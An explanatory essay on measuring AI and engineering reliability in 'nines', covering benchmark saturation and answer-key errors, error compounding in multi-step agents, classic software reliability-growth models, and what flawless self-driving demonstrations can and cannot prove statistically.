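# Benchmark progress and reliability gains in deployed AI systems

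## What a nine of reliability is and why benchmark scores hide it

Artificial intelligence systems often do well on tests and in demonstrations years before they are reliable enough to work unsupervised. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. A newer one is agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to work through tasks with many steps. Engineers measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the number of failures tenfold. Several people who build or study these systems believe that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. If they are right, a system at 90% may have most of its development ahead of it.

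Prescription renewals in Utah are a small example of the gap. In July 2025 the company Doctronic released a study of its AI system on urgent-care telehealth cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99% of cases. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which the company's AI renews prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. A wrong renewal can hurt someone, and despite the 99% result the state did not let the system start without doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterward, before the system works on its own. At a failure rate of 1%, the first 250 requests in each group would contain two or three wrong decisions.

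In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic puts overall agreement with doctors at 97% and reports no adverse events. From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. None of these figures directly measures how often the AI fails, because a doctor may disagree with a renewal that would have done no harm, and the system's own rules send some requests to a clinician. The 2025 study also covered a different job. Still, 91% agreement is only eight points below 99% but means nine times as many disagreements.

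### The formula

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for grading them, and benchmark accuracy is the share of those tasks a system gets right, usually from one run per task. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated unit of use, such as a task, a trip or a mile. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. When the unit is one task, the failure rate equals one minus the reliability. Exposure is the amount of use or testing in which failures could have appeared.

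For a reliability p, the number of nines is

n = −log10(1 − p)

or minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate. Engineers have long graded the uptime of computer services and the purity of materials this way. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Nines of Safety* (2021), proposed the same unit for risks in general.

| Reliability per task | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Average number of tasks to the first failure | Percentage points gained over the row above |
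|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.09 |

Fractions of a nine make sense too: 50% is 0.3 nines and 95% is 1.3. A system that never failed would have infinitely many.

Some research on agents uses "reliability" more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is and how much harm its failures do, and measures these separately from how often the agent succeeds. The separation is useful because an agent with 90% accuracy may fail one run in ten on every task, or it may always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. A user could plan around the second agent's failures, but running each task only once doesn't distinguish the two agents. Some newer tests therefore repeat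 each task and report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### Why a benchmark looks finished early

The last column of the table shows why percentages mislead. Going from 90% to 99% raises a score by nine points, while going from 99% to 99.9%, which removes the same proportion of the remaining failures, raises it by 0.9. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100, all the nines after the second fit into the top hundredth of the axis. The textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in its section *Nines of Reliability*, compares gains of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much.

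Researchers tend to stop using a benchmark just where the later nines begin. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern. Researchers build a benchmark when the best models score below 50%, scores rise and level off at around 90 to 95%, and the field then declares it "saturated" and moves to something harder. In nines, scores rise from less than 0.3 to between 1 and 1.3. Once the field moves on, developers have little reason to fix the remaining failures, since nobody is counting them.

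How many nines a system needs depends on its use. Tao points out that people use weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines) but would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing (three nines). Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post that accompanies their study, that agents acting alone where the stakes are high need three to five nines of accuracy. Engineering standards can be much stricter. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies noted that an error rate of 5% (1.3 nines) counts as excellent on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion (nine nines). The committee thought statistical learning alone essentially could not close such a gap. The comparison is loose, though, because the 5% is per picture,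 while aviation counts catastrophic errors per flight hour, and one misread picture need not cause a catastrophe.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key set a second limit. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless system scores about 95%, so the benchmark cannot register more than 1.3 nines. On a 300-question test with such a key, a system with a true reliability of 99% would get about 282 marks and one with 99.99% about 285, even though the second fails a hundred times less often.

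Vendrow and colleagues checked how common such errors are. They gave questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. This method undercounts the flaws, since it misses bad questions on which every model's answer matches the key. Even so, of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. One question includes the statement "You had 14 bags" and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2. On four of the fifteen benchmarks, the share of flawed questions was higher than the error rate that developers had reported for their best models.

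Wrong answer keys explained only some of the models' apparent failures. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model from the start of 2025 got everything right, and most of the models tested misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, in which "it got full of ink" refers to the coffee. The wrong keys had made real failures like this look like noise. Agent benchmarks also contain grading errors. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores for safety and predictability rise in almost every case when the researchers leave out the affected tasks.

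A benchmark's size also limits how many nines it can measure. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post by alyssavance (2022) on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of MNIST, a test of handwritten digits on which top models reach about 99.9%. The test has 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, so it can hardly measure a fourth nine. Gwern replied that 99.9% on those digits is "pretty much 100%". alyssavance agreed that some tasks are like that, but said operating heavy machinery is not one of them.

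### Nines per mile and nines per year

A number of nines needs a unit, such as per mile or per year. Kevin Kelly, on his blog *The Technium*, gives human drivers in the United States one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. That is six nines per mile against injuries and eight against deaths. Reliability is lower when measured over a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) puts the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash at very roughly 1 in 10,000, or four nines. The two fatality figures are consistent if a person travels about 10,000 miles a year, since 10,000 times the exposure removes four of the eight nines.

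Tao gives the general rule that repeating an independent risk k times removes about log10(k) nines, as long as failure stays unlikely overall. Going from a day to a year therefore removes about 2.6 nines. The rule also applies to the number of requests a customer makes. A service with three nines per request fails on average once in every thousand requests, which may mean once a year for a small firm and once every few minutes for a large one.

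A count of nines is easy to inflate because the writer can choose the unit. For example, alyssavance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and calculated one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines, against about three for a good image classifier. A commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, but many small ones, and that another decision can easily correct most of those that go wrong. The objection is sound. Counting decisions instead of miles adds two of the ten nines, and the comparison with an image classifier compares deaths with wrong labels.

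Reliability depends just as much on what counts as a failure. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they could answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Others doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks. Similarly, the system in the Utah pilot can call a clinician. A report of the AI's reliability on the requests it completes would therefore also need to give the share of requests it completes.

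### Errors over many steps

Long tasks use up nines in the same way as long exposure. Suppose that a task has N steps, that each succeeds with probability p, and that one error anywhere ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds with probability p^N. For 99% per step and 100 steps this is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so an agent that gets almost every step right fails nearly two tasks in three. Working backwards, a 99% chance of finishing the whole task requires a per-step reliability of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%. Two nines for the task take four nines for the step. At three nines per step the task succeeds about 90% of the time.

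The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors at different steps are independent and cannot be repaired. Correlation alone can change the result a great deal. Tao gives the example of a workforce in which most people do a task flawlessly however often they repeat it, and the untrained remainder always fail. If 99 workers in 100 are trained, a worker picked at random has a 99% chance of getting through one repetition and the same chance of getting through 100, because the same people fail every time. The formula would give 37% for 100 repetitions.

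Language models' errors cluster in this way. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events came second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time on one group of questions. A model with this habit is close to the untrained worker on those questions but may do well on others. For a given average failure rate, a model completes more long tasks when its errors cluster than when they are independent, but it keeps failing on the same tasks, so retrying helps little.

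Agents can also raise their success rate by repairing their errors. If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors in time, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Per-step accuracy on isolated questions does not measure this ability. The compounding formula is best treated as a baseline, and how far and in which direction real agents depart from it has to be measured.

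### The cost of the next nine

This arithmetic doesn't determine how much work each nine takes. alyssavance wrote in 2022 that each additional nine is "typically another unit of engineering effort", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made much the same claim in 2025. Kelly says each nine takes at least as much work as the last, which leaves open that the work increases. Rabanser and colleagues expect the jump from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%. For that reason, they reject a straight-line forecast from their own reliability scores, which would reach 100% in three years, but they add that "we just have to wait and see".

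The time needed to reach high reliability depends heavily on whether each nine takes as long as the one before. Suppose a team needs one year to bring a system to 90% reliability and wants to reach 99.999%, which is four more nines. If every nine takes a year, the team needs four more years. If each nine takes twice as long as the one before, it needs 30 more years, and if each takes half as long, it needs just under one. The first question is therefore how the time per nine changes in practice. The second is what early performance predicts about deployment. In this example, early performance can't distinguish the three cases, because the system is at 90% after the first year in each.

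## How failures fell with testing in engineering before AI

Long before language models existed, engineers began measuring how much testing it took to make a system more reliable. In the process they call reliability growth, a team runs a system until it fails, fixes the fault responsible and runs it again. A fault is a mistake in the design or the code, and a failure is what happens when that mistake takes effect. By the 1990s engineers had records for machines, telephone switches and large programs, and a fairly good explanation of why each tenfold improvement in reliability took so much more testing than the one before.

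### Duane's learning curve

The best-known curve comes from General Electric, where Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems under development. Very different machines turned out to improve at similar rates. If n(T) is the number of failures in the first T hours of exposure, the curve is

n(T)/T = k T^(−α)

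where k sets the starting level and α is the growth slope. On logarithmic axes the curve becomes a straight line, as NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* and its companion pages explain, so an engineer can read the slope off a plot. The left side is the average failure rate since testing began. The current failure rate is the derivative of n(T), or (1 − α) k T^(−α), and it falls in the same proportion.

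The price of a nine follows directly. Raising the total exposure from T1 to T2 divides the failure rate by (T2/T1)^α. Setting this equal to 10 gives

T2/T1 = 10^(1/α)

The total number of failures grows as T^(1−α), so it rises by a factor of 10^(1/α − 1) over the same stretch.

| Growth slope α | Growth in total exposure per nine | Growth in total failures seen per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times | about 215 times |
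| 0.4 | about 316 times | about 32 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | about 46 times | about 4.6 times |

The slopes in the table cover the range NIST gives as typical of industry. At a slope of 0.5, a machine that fails once every 10 hours after 1,000 hours of testing will fail once every 100 hours after 100,000 hours, and once every 1,000 hours after 10 million. The last column matters because each failure normally leads to a repair, so a team on this curve needs many more repairs, as well as many more hours, for each additional nine of reliability.

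The curve describes a pattern in data, and ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* notes that no underlying theory predicts its slope. The curve may also make a project look better than it is. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* objects that the model assumes reliability grows throughout the test, when growth usually stops at some point. The paper fits a well-known record of 56 failures with a slope of 0.283, at which cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 3,400 times the exposure.

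Jaaskelainen (1982), an engineer at Nokia, considered a product whose failure rate falls by the same ratio from each test to the next. If the tests are equally long, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes the same amount of testing, and the record is a curve on Duane's log-log axes rather than a straight line. Jaaskelainen reported that models with exponential ratios agreed well with practice, so the power law had alternatives even for hardware.

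### Why the remaining faults are rare

Software gave engineers a mechanism. For a 1984 study, Edward Adams went through several years of failure reports on nine of IBM's most widely used software products and estimated how often each fault would show itself to a user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the figures, which in condensed form are:

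| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of all faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1.58 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |
| Once in 15.8 to 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Once in 158 to 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Once in 1,580 to 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |

The proportions hardly varied from one product to another. Fixing the most frequent 1.4% of the faults would more than halve the failures, while fixing the rarest 61.6% would remove about 3% of the failures. Testing finds the frequent faults first because they cause the most failures. As testing continues, the team waits longer for each failure and gains less from each repair.

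These figures are enough to calculate a growth curve, assuming that engineers perfectly remove every fault the first time any user encounters it. The failure rate then falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 140 years of use, added up over all users, and to a hundredth after about 2,400 years, or 17 times as much use. Reaching a tenth requires repairing about 23% of the faults, and reaching a hundredth requires repairing another 50%. The average slope between one and 1,000 years of use is about 0.5, in the middle of the range for Duane's curve, although the calculation uses only software faults. It probably underestimates the failure rate after long use, since Adams could count only faults that somebody had encountered.

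A product with many installations can accumulate a few thousand years of use within a few calendar years. With 1,000 installations running all the time, 140 years of use takes about seven weeks and 2,400 years takes about two years and five months.

The choice of test cases also matters. Cobb and Mills calculated from the same data that tests drawn at random from expected use raise the average time between failures 21 times as efficiently as tests designed to cover every path through the code. Path coverage is as likely to find a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years as one that causes a failure every two years.

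*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows diminishing returns from testing a single program, a command and control system. By its 40th failure the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. By the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times the testing had made the system only 3.65 times as reliable. On a log-log scale that is a slope of about 0.53, so adding a full nine of reliability, a tenfold drop in the failure rate, would take about 80 times the testing. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that one program analyzed with one model is thin evidence, but they had seen the same pattern consistently in their other work.

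### A bound from the number of faults

Duane's curve has to be fitted to past failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on the failure rate after a given amount of testing, using only the number of faults at the start. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own fixed rate, that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, and that engineers find and perfectly fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

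Take a fault with failure rate λ. The chance that it stays hidden for a testing time T is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is the rate multiplied by the chance that the fault is still there:

λ e^(−λT)

A fault with a high rate contributes almost nothing because testing has almost certainly exposed it. One with a very low rate has probably survived but seldom matters. The worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/T, and at that rate the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its rate, so N faults together leave an expected failure rate of at most

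N/(eT)

For 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 27 hours. A program reaches this bound only if each of its 100 faults causes a failure once per 1,000 hours on average. After 1,000 hours of testing, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours would contribute less than 0.01% of the bound, and one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours would contribute about 0.25%.

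After 10,000 hours the bound is one failure every 272 hours. Under this bound, each additional nine of reliability takes ten times the exposure, compared with a hundred times on Duane's curve at a slope of 0.5. The two cannot both hold forever. A straight line on Duane's plot means that failures keep accumulating without limit, which requires an endless supply of faults. If the supply is finite and the fixes are perfect, the line must eventually bend downward.

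The bound also gives an estimate of how many faults a program had, because the testing time divided by the average time between failures can never exceed N/e. In the command and control system, this ratio had reached 70 by the 130th failure, so on Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions the program began with at least about 190 faults, and about 60 of them remained.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against several sets of records. Most results from a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults stayed within it. A telephone switch sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, while two of the older industrial records sometimes did worse. A refined version, which also used the switch's initial rate of about one failure a day, predicted its later rate of about one a year to within a factor of three, a respectable result for such a large fall. However, Bishop and Bloomfield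 already knew how many faults had turned up, and for the industrial systems they assumed a total 50% higher. A stricter test would have used an estimate of the number of faults made on the day of release.

The bound tends to be pessimistic for real programs because their faults differ so much in frequency. If the frequencies are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the actual failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic bound from a more realistic spread.

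The formula also implies that a developer can test longer or start with fewer faults, since halving N has the same effect as doubling T. Cobb and Mills favored starting with fewer faults, by checking code through logical argument before anyone runs it. Their best example is the software in an IBM typewriter, the Wheelwriter, which had 63,000 lines of code, millions of users and no reported failure in more than six years. They were promoting a method and chose their examples, but the typewriter does show that not all of a product's reliability has to come from fixing failures found in use.

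### When fixes add faults

Real repairs can introduce new faults, which the derivation does not account for. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures in the IBM products to earlier attempts to fix something else. If half of all repairs introduce a new fault, a team that starts with 100 faults must eventually find 200, and if every repair introduces one, the number of remaining faults never falls.

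Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the bound mostly holds in the long run even when a repair introduces a new fault. The new fault has its own limit of 1/(e × the time since the bad repair), which eventually comes close to the limit for the fault it replaced. In their experimental programs, one bad repair caused a failure far earlier than expected from the bound but had little effect on later reliability. Poor diagnosis has a lasting effect, because if a fault has to cause d failures before anyone identifies it, the bound becomes d times as high. With d = 5, the program in the worked example could fail as often as every five or six hours.

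A long-run argument is not enough when one failure can kill people. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired system for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) concludes that growth models are of "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software, chiefly because corrections add defects and reliability does not rise steadily.

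A change in how people use the system has a similar effect. Some faults are triggered only by a new kind of input, so earlier use could not have revealed them, however long the system has run. Bishop and Bloomfield expect a sawtooth pattern, in which failures jump each time the system is used in a new way and then decline. The telephone switch did become less reliable when customers installed it at new sites. Testing in one environment therefore makes a system more reliable only in that environment.

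### What testing can prove

Demonstrating a low failure rate is a separate problem from reaching it. Littlewood and Strigini note that civil aviation's seemingly extreme limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure such low failure rates by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a test of one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average to 114 years, but a single failure is hardly enough to estimate a rate.

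A growth model can extrapolate from early repairs, but it does not shorten the wait for later faults to appear. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the model for the first program, each repair divides the failure rate by about four, so the work per nine, measured in repairs, stays constant at between one and two. At ten inputs a second, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the corresponding waits ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

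Even the assumption that each repair cuts the failure rate by a constant factor is optimistic. Between the first program's third and sixth repairs, its measured failure rate fell by a factor of only 3.4, compared with about 70 on the fitted line. Butler and Finelli accepted the model for the sake of argument and still found that the testing would take impractically long.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester may conclude from a run with no failures at all. For someone with no prior knowledge of the system, they derived the chance of surviving a further time t after a flawless run of length t0:

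t0/(t0 + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is one half. For a 99% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours, the tester needs 99,000 failure-free hours, and for 99.9% nearly a million. Each tenfold cut in the chance of failure takes about ten times as much failure-free testing, even if the system was perfect from the first day. Other evidence, such as the record of similar products, can help, but it has to be very strong. To be confident in a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an engineer must have more or less believed in the million before testing began.

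Computing has since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long test runs feasible. But they caution that an error in the simulator, or in the program that judges whether each answer was right, can spoil a billion hours of results. They also reject a fixed ceiling of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which other writers had attributed to them, and say the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its builders can afford.

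### Power laws in machine learning

Machine learning has a similar curve, with training data or computing power in place of testing time. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs were fitting power laws to the test error of classifiers in 1993. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) reported power laws in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 720 times the data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 200 trillion times at 0.07, where in practice a developer needs a better method. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) extended the pattern to large language models, but it measured how well a model predicts text, which is not a failure rate.

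Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), propose an explanation much like Adams's. They suggest that a network learns many separate skills, the most frequently needed first, so later training goes into skills that are rarely needed. Liu, Liu and Gore, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), question whether rarity is the main cause. They derive a power law in model size from the way a network packs many features into limited space, and in their account it appears for a wide range of feature frequencies.

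The parallel is imperfect because more training data can improve a model on all kinds of input at once, whereas a software repair usually removes one fault. The learning curves also flatten where ambiguous inputs or wrong labels cause the remaining error.

### Hours, repairs and years

If work means hours of testing, each extra nine of reliability takes more work than the last in all the main models here. Each nine multiplies the total testing time by ten under Bishop and Bloomfield's bound and by about 50 to 2,000 on typical Duane curves. If work means repairs, each nine can take the same amount. This happens in Butler and Finelli's fitted model, and also when each tenfold band of failure frequency contains the same number of faults. But in the IBM data the second nine took about twice as many repairs as the first, and on a Duane curve with a slope of 0.5 each nine multiplies the total number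 of repairs by ten.

Calendar time depends on how fast exposure accumulates. If total exposure grows by a factor G every year, a system on Duane's curve gains

α log10(G)

nines per year. This number is constant, so exponential growth in exposure turns a power law into equal time per nine. With a slope of 0.5 and exposure that doubles every year, each nine takes about 6.6 years. If exposure grows tenfold every year, each takes two. A team that runs the same number of test machines all year round gets no such help, and a nine that it would reach after one year is followed by the next after 100. The same formula applies to a learning curve in machine learning, with data or compute in place of exposure.

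A steady gain of one nine per year, as in the simplest case of the previous section, is therefore a demanding assumption. At a slope of 0.5, it requires exposure to grow a hundredfold every year, or 100 million times over four years. The cost of testing grows just as fast unless each hour gets cheaper, either through simulation or because customers supply the hours by using the product. IBM's customers supplied hours this way, but the software failures they encountered were mostly a nuisance. A company whose product can injure people has to make it fairly safe before relying on customers for exposure.

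## Self-driving demonstrations from 1986 to 2016 and how little a perfect drive proves

For their first thirty years, self-driving cars were driven very little. Universities and later companies ran a few vehicles with engineers on board, and the public followed the technology mainly through demonstrations. Some demonstrations were remarkable, and more than once they persuaded experienced people that driverless cars were only a few years away.

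### The drives

A Carnegie Mellon University truck was already driving itself on roads in 1986, as Karpathy recalled in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In 1995, two of the university's researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, took a minivan called Navlab 5 from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The computer only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

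The steering program found the center of the lane from painted markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. Pomerleau had written it in a few months and, according to Jalopnik, needed to go beyond the local roads to test it properly. He was fairly confident it would work more than 90% of the time. It did better, but the researchers had to take the wheel because of newly paved roads without markings, low sun and shadows.

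The van steered itself for 98% of the distance, but that percentage doesn't measure how often it failed. The 50 miles of manual steering could have been one long stretch of fresh asphalt or 100 half-mile stretches, and in the second case the program would have failed about every 28 miles.

In November 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues tested their car, VaMP, on a drive from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It used black-and-white cameras to control both its speed and its steering. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports more than 1,600 km (1,000 miles) of automated driving at up to 180 km/h, with over 400 lane changes. A safety driver triggered each lane change because the car could not see behind itself, and at top speed the driver also watched for distant obstacles. The longest unbroken stretch was about 160 km, so there must have been at least nine interruptions,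 or roughly one every 100 miles at best. The team concluded that the next system needed, above all, to detect its own errors.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then organized three contests. DARPA chose the courses, which teams giving demonstrations had done for themselves, and the failures were public. In March 2004 no vehicle finished a desert course of about 142 miles, and the best covered just over seven. In October 2005 five of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, led by Stanford's Stanley. This was great progress in 19 months, but most of the field still broke down, crashed or got stuck. In 2007 the vehicles had to follow traffic rules on the streets of a disused air base. Six of 11 finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won.

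Google started its own project in 2009 and set the team a goal of completing ten 100-mile routes without the driver taking over. The team met it by 2010. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organization RAND, reports that Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode through 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. Karpathy told Patel about a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 that was "basically" perfect. After it, he thought the technology was very close.

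In early 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi crossed the country from west to east, about 3,400 miles, and drove itself for 99% of the way, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The share of the distance driven by a human had fallen from 1.8% to 1% in twenty years, a gain of about a quarter of a nine. This comparison understates the progress, because the computer in the 1995 minivan only steered.

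### Three forecasts

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Five years later, some residents of the Phoenix suburbs could ride in them, with a company employee behind the wheel.

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride service in 2021. No such service existed by the end of 2021. Argo AI, which was developing the software with Ford's money, closed in 2022.

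Pomerleau was more cautious, telling Carnegie Mellon University in July 2015 that commercially available autonomous vehicles were probably five or ten years away, or between 2020 and 2025. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxi rides to the public around Phoenix. But at the end of 2025 nobody could buy a car that never needed a human driver. His estimate was about right for taxis but too optimistic for private cars. In 1995 he and his colleagues had put fully autonomous driving 10 to 20 years away, so the expected wait had only halved in twenty years.

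These three well-known forecasts aren't a representative sample, but they show that people close to the technology could watch it drive well and still misjudge how much work remained, partly for statistical reasons.

### What a run without failures can exclude

Suppose that a car fails with probability p on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it completes n miles without a failure is

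(1 − p)^n

After n flawless miles, an observer can ask how high p would have to be for such a run to be a surprise, with a chance of only 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations in a row without complications can exclude a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

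Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a car whose true failure rate was above the limit would complete a flawless run this long at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what the observer knew about the car beforehand.

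The rule of three still holds when a test stops just before its first failure. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation in which inspectors check products until they find a defect, then set an upper limit on the defect rate of 3/n, where n is the number of good products before the defect. The true defect rate was below that limit about 95% of the time, and almost every time when the inspectors stopped halfway to the first defect.

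Suppose a car completes a perfect ride of 40 miles, where a failure is any error that would have forced a driver to take over. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 3/40 per mile, or one failure every 13 miles. A passenger can rule out a car that fails more often than that, but little else. The limit corresponds to 1.1 nines per mile, while human drivers have about eight nines per mile when only fatal crashes count as failures.

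The next table shows how often cars of different quality would give such a ride. The last column gives the chance that at least one of five rides is perfect.

| Average distance between failures | Chance that one 40-mile ride is perfect | Chance of at least one perfect ride in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 2% | 9% |
| 20 miles | 14% | 52% |
| 40 miles | 37% | 90% |
| 100 miles | 67% | 99.6% |
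| 1,000 miles | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 miles | 99.96% | nearly 100% |

The cars in the last two rows differ by two nines of reliability. If each nine takes the same work, much of the development separates the two cars, yet a passenger would almost certainly have a perfect ride in either.

### Routes, rehearsals and unreported attempts

The rule of three applies only if the trial miles are like the miles the car will drive later. A presenter who picks the route can easily violate this condition. If a car fails on half of all miles with roadworks and nowhere else, and roadworks make up one mile in 100 of ordinary driving, it will fail on average once every 200 miles in ordinary use. On a route without roadworks it will never fail, so even a million miles there would not reveal the problem. Both long drives of 1995 were mainly on highways, where a car rarely meets pedestrians or cross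 traffic.

Rehearsal has a similar effect. If engineers drive the route many times beforehand and fix whatever goes wrong, they remove the faults that the demonstration could have exposed, but not those that only other roads would trigger. Pomerleau and Jochem instead wanted unfamiliar roads because they expected the program to fail on some of them, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that they had met five or six variations of road type by the time they reached Las Vegas. They learned more about the program's weaknesses from the 50 miles they steered manually than they would have from a flawless trip on a familiar road.

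If a team makes five attempts and shows only the best, a car that fails on average once every 20 miles has an even chance of producing a perfect 40-mile ride. Observers can correct for this if they know there were five attempts, which weakens the limit from one failure every 13 miles to one every nine. They can't calculate a limit without knowing the number of attempts.

A goal like Google's ten routes can hide a high failure rate if the team may restart a route after each failure. A car that fails once every 50 miles on average completes a given 100-mile route 14% of the time, so its team needs about seven attempts per route. After completing all ten, the team can report 1,000 flawless miles. Someone who took those miles for the whole record would conclude that the car fails at most once every 333 miles, when it actually fails nearly seven times as often.

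### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

Real test programs count every mile, which removes the problem of hidden attempts. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles such a program would need in order to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If p is this rate, the rule of three gives

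n ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years without a single death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Google's 1.3 million miles were far too few. Human drivers would be expected to cause only 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how often Google's cars would have fatal crashes.

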